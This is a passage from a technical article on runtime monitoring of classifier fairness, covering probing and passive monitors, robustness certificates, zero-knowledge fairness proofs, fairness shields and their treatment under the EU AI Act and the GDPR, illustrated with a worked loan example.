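The disagreement is about what makes a decision unfair. If the lender wronged B by giving A a loan and refusing B, both applicants must be real. But the lender may instead have wronged B by letting a trivial difference decide B's application. In that case, the decision was unfair even if A never applied, and comparing B with an invented applicant is enough to show this.

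Alexa's case supports the second view. Her score would have been higher if she had attended a lower-ranked university, which makes no sense regardless of who else applied. The lender's case supports it less. B missed the threshold by 0.01, and possible applicants fall just on either side of any threshold. A probing monitor will therefore flag people near the threshold even if the lender has applied a sensible rule correctly. Baum and colleagues accept unnecessary alarms because a competent overseer can dismiss a bad comparison but cannot act on one the monitor never made.

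For a busy lender, the choice between a probing monitor and a passive one may matter little in the long run. If applicants are spread evenly, an ideal probing monitor flags about 16% of them from the first day, and a passive monitor's rate approaches that figure as its memory fills. But a passive monitor never goes back to flag people such as A, whose neighbours applied later.

A passive monitor seldom finds two photographs close enough to compare, while a probing monitor can test every photograph. But the probing monitor may raise too many alarms to be useful, because many photographs have a neighbour with a different label, even for the most robust classifiers. An operator would then learn that the classifier is fragile but not which photographs deserve attention.

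### What probing costs

A probing monitor needs permission to run the classifier on hypothetical applications, and these runs must have no side effects, such as an entry in a credit file. An auditor who has only the lender's records cannot run the classifier this way. A dishonest lender could also answer the monitor's queries with a fairer rule than the one it applies to customers, much as some diesel cars cleaned their exhaust properly only during official tests. A passive monitor uses decisions that took effect, so it avoids this problem if the records are genuine.

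Probing also takes more computation. Biewer and colleagues say that their search needs several hundred iterations, each running the classifier once. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 500 runs take five seconds. On personal data, Gupta and colleagues' brute-force monitor took less than a millisecond per decision and didn't need extra runs of the classifier. However, a probing monitor doesn't have to store past applicants' data, which saves memory and protects their privacy. A security tool that looks for streams of near-identical inputs could mistake a probing monitor for an attacker.

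A search that changes each feature freely can produce implausible applicants. For example, if a lender records age and years of employment, the search might compare a 24-year-old with a 21-year-old who has worked for ten years. An operator can exclude impossible combinations, but has to describe them first.

The most important limitation is that the search can miss violations. A negative score proves that a violation exists, but a positive score may only mean that the search ran out of time. Biewer and colleagues warn designers not to give overseers the impression that a positive score proves the system fair to an applicant. A passive monitor with an exact search never misses a violation between two stored decisions. A sensible monitor therefore first compares the new decision with the stored ones, which requires no queries, and then searches for a hypothetical counterpart. When B arrives,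 this monitor will find A even if the search would have missed every refused or approved neighbour.

Applicants could also exploit the results. If B learned that an income of 0.62 would have been enough, B could resubmit with a slightly inflated figure. Biewer and colleagues therefore suggest restricting access to the monitor's output.

### Other ways to check a live input

Baum and colleagues' search is one of several checks that an operator can run on each decision. They need different kinds of access and establish different things:

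| Check | Access needed | What it establishes for one live input |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a protected attribute | Queries | Whether changing that attribute alone changes the label |
| Prediction sensitivity | The model's internals | How strongly the output depends on group membership |
| Random sampling | Queries that return confidence scores | Roughly how often a random change would alter the label |
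| Randomised smoothing | Queries, and control over the final answer | With high confidence, that no input within some radius gets a different answer |
| Local verification | The model's internals | That no similar input gets a different label |

The hypothetical comparison that takes the fewest extra queries changes only protected attributes. If the lender records ethnic group, the monitor resubmits A's application with each of the other groups and checks whether the decision changes. With two sexes and five ethnic groups there are ten combinations, so the monitor needs nine queries beyond the original application. If it tries them all and finds no change, A's decision does not depend on sex or ethnic group when the rest of the application stays the same.

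However, flipping the attribute only detects direct use of it. The university's program never received Alexa's race, so the monitor would have nothing to flip, even though her university might have served as a stand-in for race.

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, tried to detect such indirect effects. Their measure is meant to show whether a prediction would have been different if the person had belonged to another demographic group. It can account for correlations between group membership and other features, and it doesn't need the person's group at prediction time. It detected violations effectively in their experiments. But it relies on gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes, and a monitor needs the model's internals to compute these exactly. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, so it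 can miss a sudden jump in the output a little further away, such as the one in the modified hiring program.

### Estimating robustness from random changes

Instead of searching for the worst neighbour, a monitor can estimate how many neighbours are bad. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, describe how an existing method called RoMA does this:

1. It makes many random changes to the input, none larger than ε, and runs the classifier on each result.
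2. For each result, it records the highest confidence that the classifier gives to any incorrect label.
3. It tests whether these confidences follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and tests again.
4. It uses the fitted bell curve to calculate the probability that a random change would push an incorrect label's confidence above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the recorded confidences average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average, so the estimated probability of failure is about 0.009%. If the monitor only counted failures and found none in 1,000 samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on that probability would be about 0.3%. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming a normal distribution.

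*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) tested RoMA against an exact method. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true values. On five ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took less than 16 minutes per network, but the exact method did not finish within 24 hours, so the accuracy of RoMA's estimates there is unknown.

The paper then applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. For each of 1,821 sentences, it generated up to 1,000 variations by replacing words with similar ones. On average, one version still labeled 97.2% of the variations correctly, and the other 96.6%. The test took less than 36 minutes on one graphics processor, or just over a second per sentence. That is fast enough to monitor some services, but the operator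 has to run the model up to 1,000 extra times for each sentence.

The confidences followed a normal distribution for only 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other, so the formal guarantee didn't apply to the rest. With typing errors instead of similar words, the data failed the normality test even after rescaling. Even so, the estimates from a sample of 500 sentences (94.44% and 93.94%) were close to the results when the researchers tried every possible single-letter replacement in all 1,821 (94.61% and 93.84%).

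RoMA covers random changes, not ones an attacker picks. If 28 in 1,000 rewordings change the label, an ordinary user will seldom come across one, but an attacker who can try them all will find one. For a monitor that applies the pair condition, even one such rewording is a violation. Levy and Perl present RoMA as a way to certify systems against ordinary faults and say their framework covers neither attacks nor fairness.

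They want a regulator to set the acceptable failure rate before deployment, and suggest one in a billion for a car's emergency braking. A runtime monitor would switch the car to a safe fallback when conditions went beyond those tested, such as in extreme weather. The required sample size is a serious obstacle. They propose to calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence.

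Language models that write free text are harder to check because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar point out that comparing two outputs is therefore not enough, and that comparing the full distributions of outputs would take too much computation. Their statistical test needs only queries to the model, and shows whether a change to the input made a significant difference and how large it was. They also control the error rate when testing several changes. A monitor would need to do the same across its live inputs, because 10,000 separate tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms for a model that ignored the changes.

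### Certificates for single decisions

Randomised smoothing takes a vote among noisy copies of an input, a method Sun and colleagues studied in fog and frost. Its guarantee also covers an attacker's changes. If all of 1,000 noisy copies of a live input get the same label, the probability that a noisy copy gets that label is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, this gives a certified radius of about 1.23 in L2 distance. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.9.

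Adding noise with σ = 0.05 to income and debt would leave A approved in about 61% of the copies. The certified radius would be about 0.014, which is exactly A's distance from the threshold. The certificate applies to the majority answer rather than the classifier's original one, so the lender would have to decide loans by majority vote to use it.

An operator with access to the weights can run a local verifier on each live input instead. If the verifier succeeds, it proves that the classifier is robust at that input, which a probing search cannot do merely by finding no counterexample. Verification can also be fast, as with Murray's certifier for fully connected networks. If the verifier cannot prove an input robust, the monitor can still search for a counterexample.

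The customer has to trust the operator's verifier, because the weights are usually secret. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Before deployment, the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to its network's weights. The commitment hides the weights but prevents the operator from changing them later or using different networks for different customers. Each customer then receives a decision, a certified radius and a proof that the operator computed both from the committed network.

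To find the radius, FairProof fixes the sensitive attribute, such as sex, at each of its possible values in turn. A ReLU network divides the remaining input space into flat-sided regions, and its scores change linearly within each one. Starting from the customer's region, the algorithm examines the sides in order of distance until it finds one where the label changes. It uses a lower bound on each distance, which is easier to prove than the exact distance. The certificate is the smallest result over all values of the sensitive attribute. For the loan classifier, it would be about 0.007 for B, 0.014 for A and 0.18 for C.

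The smallest radius is a meaningful certificate only if the customer's own label also stays the same for every value of the sensitive attribute. Suppose a lender approved every man and refused every woman. The label would never change within either group, so both radii would be unlimited even though the rule is plainly unfair. The steps that Yadav and colleagues list don't include comparing the customer's label across values of the attribute, but a customer could do this by submitting the same application with the attribute flipped.

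FairProof's main drawback is the computation it requires. On the German credit data, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce, though customers can check one within seconds. The networks had two hidden layers with six to ten neurons in total. The lender also has to process all the network's regions before deployment, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

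Later systems handle much larger networks but prove something different. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) produced a zero-knowledge proof of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that this proof uses aggregated statistics to cover the model as a whole and gives weaker bounds. A customer who received the proof would know that the lender's model met a general fairness bound, but not how far their own application was from getting a different answer. PANDA, the system presented in *Certified but Private*, certifies robustness properties without revealing the weights.

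## What an alarm shows and what can be done about it

When the lender's monitor reports A and B, it has established that two rows in the lender's records lie within 0.05 of each other and have opposite outputs. Anyone who concludes from this that the lender treated B unfairly also assumes four other things:

1. The distance captures what matters for a loan.
2. The rows describe A and B correctly.
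3. No good reason justifies the different answers.
4. The lender gave the wrong answer to B, and not to A.

Someone who concludes only that the classifier made a mistake doesn't need the last assumption but must assume that either both applicants would have repaid or neither would have. If A repays and B would have defaulted, the classifier was right about both.

### Whether the two applicants were similar

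Suppose the lender adds years in current job to its distance as a third feature, and the scaled values are 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B. The L∞ distance between them rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and the alarm disappears, although both applicants got the same answers as before. Adding a feature can never reduce an L∞ distance, so a lender that sets its own distance can get rid of alarms by adding features until hardly any two applicants count as similar. This is a good reason to let a regulator or another outside body set the distance.

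That body would still have to decide which attributes are relevant and how much each one counts. Gupta and Kamble point out that harmless-looking attributes, such as postcode, education or taste in music, can correlate with membership of a protected group. If two ethnic groups live in different districts and the distance includes postcode, the monitor will rarely compare people across the groups. Leaving postcode out allows those comparisons, but the monitor may then also match people who differ in something a lender can fairly consider, such as local house prices. Baum and colleagues call choosing suitable settings an open research problem. They add that nobody should tailor the settings to particular applicants, because the monitor would then introduce unfairness of its own.

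Even with an agreed distance, small errors in the data can change the result. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies audits that compare each person's prediction with those of the k most similar people and average the agreement. Suppose k is ten and an applicant's nine nearest neighbours got the same prediction as the applicant. The tenth, at distance 0.100, got the opposite prediction, and the eleventh, at 0.102, got the same prediction as the applicant. Rounding the data differently could swap the tenth and eleventh neighbours, which would raise the applicant's agreement from 90% to 100% without changing any prediction.

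If each person's features move by at most η, the distance between two people changes by at most 2η. The gap between a person's distances to their farthest neighbour and their nearest non-neighbour can therefore shrink by at most 4η, so the person keeps the same neighbours if this gap is larger than 4η. Maity proves that no smaller multiple of η would be enough. In the example, the gap is 0.002, so the neighbours are guaranteed to stay the same only if features move by less than 0.0005.

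Maity then made small random changes to three datasets, Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, while keeping a simple classifier's predictions fixed. The neighbourhoods and the audit's results both changed most on COMPAS. Scores based on the median neighbour were steadier than those based only on the worst one. A monitor that raises an alarm after a single conflict resembles the worst-neighbour score, so its alarms may be similarly sensitive to small changes in the data.

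A monitor with a fixed ε doesn't rank neighbours, but errors in the data can still move a pair across the ε limit. By the 2η bound, an alarm is secure if the distance between the two people is at least 2η below ε. A and B are 0.02 apart, so with ε = 0.05 their alarm stands despite errors of up to 0.015 in each person's figures. An alarm about two people 0.049 apart could disappear after errors of 0.001. Operators should therefore record the distance with each alarm.

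### Which of the two decisions was wrong

In Baum and colleagues' example of a fictional university, the program scored Alexa too low and John too high, and the overseer could tell only by looking into their applications.

The direction of the difference can also help a reviewer decide which alarms to check first. B has less income and more debt than A, so a rule that rewards income and penalises debt can approve A and refuse B. If the lender had approved B and refused A, no such rule could produce both answers, and at least one would be wrong by the lender's own standards. Alexa's case is like this, because attending a lower-ranked university would have raised her score. A reviewer with limited time should start with alarms in which the stronger applicant got the worse answer, which the 0.20 rule never causes.

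If A later defaults, the lender has some reason to think that it should have refused the loan. But it never learns whether B would have repaid, because B got no loan. Over time, the lender will therefore find many more wrong approvals than wrong refusals in its records.

### Where to draw the line

Wherever the lender sets the threshold, some near-identical applicants will fall on opposite sides, so the split alone does not prove that the lender was unfair. The lender can defend a threshold if it uses relevant features, applies the rule to everyone and has a reason for the cut-off. For example, 0.20 might be the score at which the average loan breaks even. A published threshold is also predictable and leaves little room for favouritism.

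But this defence is weak for the applicants closest to the cutoff. If loans break even at 0.20, the lender gains almost nothing by approving A and would lose almost nothing by approving B, while the loan may matter a great deal to B. The data may also be too imprecise to separate them. Their scores differ by 0.03, so if the lender knows incomes only to within 0.05, B may be the stronger applicant.

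One alternative is to approve people by lottery within a band of scores. If the chance of approval rose steadily from 0% at a score of 0.10 to 100% at 0.30, A would have a 60% chance of a loan, B would have a 45% chance, and C would be certain to get one. Another is to vary the size of the loan, so that B gets slightly less than A instead of nothing. Both soften the jump, but the lottery makes approval partly a matter of chance, which some applicants may find no fairer than a threshold.

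### When different treatment is discrimination

Baum and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason, and note that this definition also appears in law. They think people must largely use judgment to decide whether a reason justifies the treatment, so they treat an alarm as a sign of possible discrimination, not proof.

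The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 also requires a connection to a protected characteristic. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. If the lender refused B only because of a score of 0.19, the refusal was not on those grounds, even if A and B belong to different ethnic groups. The words "would be" allow comparison with a hypothetical person, so the invented applicants used by a probing monitor may also be relevant.

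The directive also covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Comparing one pair of applicants can't show that a group is disadvantaged. In Alexa's case, the university would have to find out how its program scores applicants from many institutions and who attends those institutions.

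### Unfairness that causes no alarm

Baum and colleagues list five places where unfairness can enter a decision: the world itself, the input data, the system, a person's interpretation of the output and that person's final decision. Their monitor is designed to find only unfairness that the system introduces.

Biased data can prevent the monitor from making a comparison it should make. Suppose someone earns as much as A and has the same debt, but the lender's form leaves out income from second jobs, so the recorded income is 0.50 instead of 0.62. The lender computes a score of 0.10 and refuses the loan. This row is 0.12 from A's, so the monitor doesn't compare the two. If people in one ethnic group more often have second jobs, the form will put the group at a disadvantage without causing an alarm. A classifier that treats every member of a group equally badly also causes no alarm. The pair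 condition also doesn't cover the other half of Baum and colleagues' definition, treating different cases alike.

A monitor of the classifier's outputs also misses unfairness by the loan officer, who might overrule the classifier for some applicants but not for others like them. An operator can catch this by recording the final decision next to the classifier's output and monitoring both.

### Decisions that bind later ones

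If the lender approves A first and then rejects B, the alarm comes while B's application is still open, and the lender can easily reconsider it. If B applies first, the alarm comes only when A is approved. A has no reason to complain, but B may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender will find B only if someone reads the witness set.

Gupta and Kamble's fairness-in-hindsight would let B's earlier refusal stand, because it compares each decision only with those before it. Let decisions be loan amounts from 0 to 1. If an earlier person c′ got x′, a later person c must get an amount x with

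x ≥ x′ − K·d(c, c′),

where K sets how quickly the amount may fall with distance. With K = 5, if A got half the maximum loan, B must get at least 0.40. Fairness-across-time also sets an upper limit, which here is 0.60.

They measure the cost of each requirement by its regret, the utility a lender loses over T decisions compared with the best individually fair rule for someone who already knows who repays. Under fairness-across-time, it usually grows in proportion to T. For fairness-in-hindsight, they designed an algorithm called Cautious Fair Exploration (CAFE):

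1. It gives everyone the same small loan, of size s.
2. It watches repayments until one hypothesis about who repays is more than T times as likely as each of the others, given the data.
3. It switches to the best fair rule for that hypothesis, but still lends everyone at least s.

The difficulty is choosing s. Almost everybody repays a tiny loan, so tiny loans reveal little. A large s teaches the lender faster but commits it to lending at least that much to bad risks from then on. If the information from a loan shrinks in proportion to sᴹ as s becomes small, CAFE's regret grows no faster than

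T^(M/(M+1)) · log T.

With M = 0, this is log T. For a million decisions with M = 1, CAFE starts at a thousandth of the maximum loan, and the first factor is 1,000. With M = 2, it starts at a hundredth, and the factor is 10,000. In every case, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

Gupta and Kamble also prove that, in the worst case, no policy that is fair in hindsight can do substantially better. In one of their examples, the lender could learn everything it needs to know from a single full-sized loan. But if that loan turned out to be a mistake, the lender would have to keep making full-sized loans.

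Precedent works badly with yes-or-no answers and a fixed ε. Once the lender has approved A, it must approve anyone within 0.05 of A, then anyone within 0.05 of them, and so on. Each applicant in this chain could have 0.05 less income and 0.05 more debt than the one before. The twelfth would have an income of 0.02 and a debt of 1.00, and the lender would still have to approve them. Gupta and Kamble's condition avoids the problem because the required minimum falls with distance. If d obeys the triangle inequality, giving each applicant in a chain their minimum can't raise anyone's minimum above the one A's loan already implies.

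### Reviewing and correcting decisions

A human reviewer can check the assumptions that a monitor cannot. Biewer and colleagues suggest that the reviewer look at each case if there are few alarms. If there are many, or the cases form a worrying pattern, the operator should stop using the system until the cause is known. The operator may then withdraw the system entirely or only for some uses, such as decisions about a particular group. However, a lender with a sensible threshold and many applicants should expect many alarms, so a high number alone is a poor reason to stop using the system.

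Baum and colleagues expect a monitor to help reviewers judge when to rely on a system, but say this still needs testing with real users. They also argue on moral grounds that someone who cannot tell whether a black box is unfair can't properly be held responsible for its unfair decisions, and that a monitor gives reviewers some of the knowledge they need to be held responsible.

Reversing a decision doesn't always end the conflict. Suppose the lender had earlier refused D, who has an income of 0.56 and a debt of 0.43. D is 0.04 from B but 0.06 from A. Refusing B conflicts with A's approval and approving B conflicts with D's refusal, so either decision causes an alarm. The reviewer should therefore decide B's case on its merits and then consider whether to reconsider D's. The lender can rarely take back A's loan once it has paid it out.

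The lender can also abstain, releasing the classifier's answer only when it conflicts with no answer already released and sending all other cases to a loan officer. The released answers would then contain no violation. If applicants are spread evenly, the officer would get at most about 16% of them. But the officer's decisions could still conflict with the released answers.

Before retraining, someone has to decide which label B should have had. If the developers relabel B as approved, the new boundary will separate B from someone else. Retraining makes more sense when the alarms reveal a mistake, such as a score that falls when an applicant's income rises.

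### Shields for group fairness

A shield is a program that monitors decisions and can overrule them before they take effect. In *Fairness Shields* (2024), Cano, Henzinger and colleagues built shields that keep the difference between two groups' approval rates below a limit. For each applicant, the shield receives only their group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of changing it.

The basic version guarantees fairness after a fixed number of decisions at the lowest expected penalty. It works backwards from the last decision, assigning a penalty of zero to a final record within the limit and an infinite penalty to one outside it. For every earlier stage, the shield computes whether accepting or changing the recommendation leads to the lower expected penalty, given how likely each kind of applicant is to come next. It needs only the number of applicants and approvals in each of the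 two groups, so preparing a shield for 100 decisions takes about a second. If the estimate of future applicants is wrong, the shield may intervene more than necessary, but the fairness guarantee still holds.

Suppose the gap between two groups' approval rates must be at most 20 percentage points after four applicants. So far the lender has approved one of two applicants from the first group and refused the only applicant from the second. The fourth applicant is from the second group. Refusing them would leave a gap of 50 points and approving them would leave none, so the shield approves them whatever the classifier recommended. If the two applicants from the second group were identical, they have received opposite decisions. A shield for group fairness can therefore cause the violations that a monitor of individual fairness is meant to detect.

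In simulations on four datasets, classifiers without a shield broke the limit on approval rates in 44% of cases. They broke a limit on equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among qualified people, in 65% of cases. With shields, they never broke either limit. At a limit of 10 points, the shields reduced accuracy by less than 9% in every test on approval rates, but by more than 50% in some tests on equal opportunity.

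A shield that starts over each period can let the gap in approval rates exceed the limit over a longer time. Suppose one person from the first group and nine from the second apply in March, and the lender refuses them all. In April, nine from the first group and one from the second apply, and the lender approves them all. The gap is zero in each month, but over both months the lender has approved 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Cano and colleagues therefore also built a version that takes earlier periods into account, and it met the limit in all of their tests.

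These shields either force a decision or leave it alone. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes shields that change decisions at random, and more often as the record becomes less fair. Its main example is a website that should show two companies' adverts equally often. If x is the first company's share so far, one of its shields intervenes with probability 4(x − 0.5)², which the paper calls the "energy". At a share of 60%, the shield replaces 4% of that company's further adverts, and at 80% it replaces 36%.

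If the website's own program picks the first company 65% of the time, the shield must keep replacing 23% of that company's adverts even after the shares are equal, because 0.65 × 0.77 is about 0.50. In the long run, it replaces 15% of all decisions. For a program whose probabilities stay fixed, the paper proves that a suitable shield makes the share converge to its target. The share also stays within a wider tolerated range with high probability after an initial period.

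In tests with two groups of people, energy shields changed about 25 decisions, and the average gap between the groups' approval rates after 500 decisions was 2.6 percentage points. Of two earlier kinds of shield, one changed about 24 decisions, with a gap of 3.6 points, and the other changed about 6, with a gap of 7.2 points. Because energy shields act at random, they can give identical people different answers.

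### A shield for individual fairness

The 2026 paper describes the earlier shields as the only previous work to enforce fairness at runtime, and Cano and colleagues mention no equivalent for individual fairness.

The task is harder because a violation is permanent, whereas an average can recover. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues keep an approval rate within 1/t of any chosen value after t decisions by approving the next person if the rate is at or below that value and refusing them otherwise. No comparable rule exists for yes-or-no decisions under the pair condition. Once a shield has approved one person and refused another, enough people between them may apply, as B did between A and D, to make a violation unavoidable. Only a shield that gives everyone the same answer can rule this out. A shield that can also abstain can give a guarantee, but only for the cases it decides itself.

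When outputs are amounts or probabilities, a shield could enforce fairness-across-time by moving each output into the range that earlier decisions allow. This range is never empty if the distance obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose c′ got x′ and c″ got x″. For a new person c, the first decision sets a lower limit of x′ − K·d(c, c′), and the second an upper limit of x″ + K·d(c, c″). The earlier decisions were fair to each other, so

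x′ − x″ ≤ K·d(c′, c″) ≤ K·d(c, c′) + K·d(c, c″),

which means that the lower limit never exceeds the upper one. This shield would carry the cost that Gupta and Kamble calculated for fairness-across-time. Enforcing only the lower limit would give fairness-in-hindsight instead.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Baum and colleagues described the main duties in 2024:

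- **Human oversight:** providers must design the system so that people can oversee it, and deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Deployer monitoring:** deployers must inform the provider and suspend use if they identify a serious incident or malfunction.
- **Post-market monitoring:** providers must monitor their systems after sale, in proportion to the risks, and correct those that no longer meet the requirements.

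Baum and colleagues argue that operators are legally obliged to use a tool like their fairness monitor if effective oversight is impossible without it. This argument favours their own tool, and the Act doesn't mention comparing pairs of decisions. It is also unclear when an alarm would amount to a malfunction. It would be absurd to suspend a lending system because A and B fell on opposite sides of a threshold, but a series of cases in which the stronger applicant got the worse answer might justify it.

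As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A monitor can use these logs only if they include the system's inputs and outputs. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so the date that applies to an operator depends on the Act's latest text.

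### Privacy and the stored decisions

A monitor that compares each applicant with all earlier ones needs a permanent record of people's finances, including those of people the lender refused. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Checking for unfairness may be a legitimate purpose, but the lender would have to explain why it needs a refused applicant's details years later. If it deletes them after six months, the monitor will miss conflicts with decisions older than that.

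Baumeister and colleagues note that fairness monitoring often relies on sensitive data about people's demographics and behaviour, and they plan to add formal privacy guarantees to FairMon. For a monitor that compares pairs, the lender can at least remove names and keep only the features that the distance uses. It can also round each stored income and debt to the nearest 0.01. This changes each value by at most 0.005, so the L∞ distance to a new applicant is wrong by at most 0.005. The monitor could still be sure that B was within 0.05 of A. But a record with many features may identify someone even after the lender removes the name and rounds the figures.

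Explaining an alarm can also reveal personal data. If the lender told B that a similar applicant got a loan, B could work out that this person's income was between 0.55 and 0.65 and their debt between 0.36 and 0.46. In a small town, that might be enough to identify A. The lender could still use A's record to detect the conflict but use an invented applicant to explain it to B.
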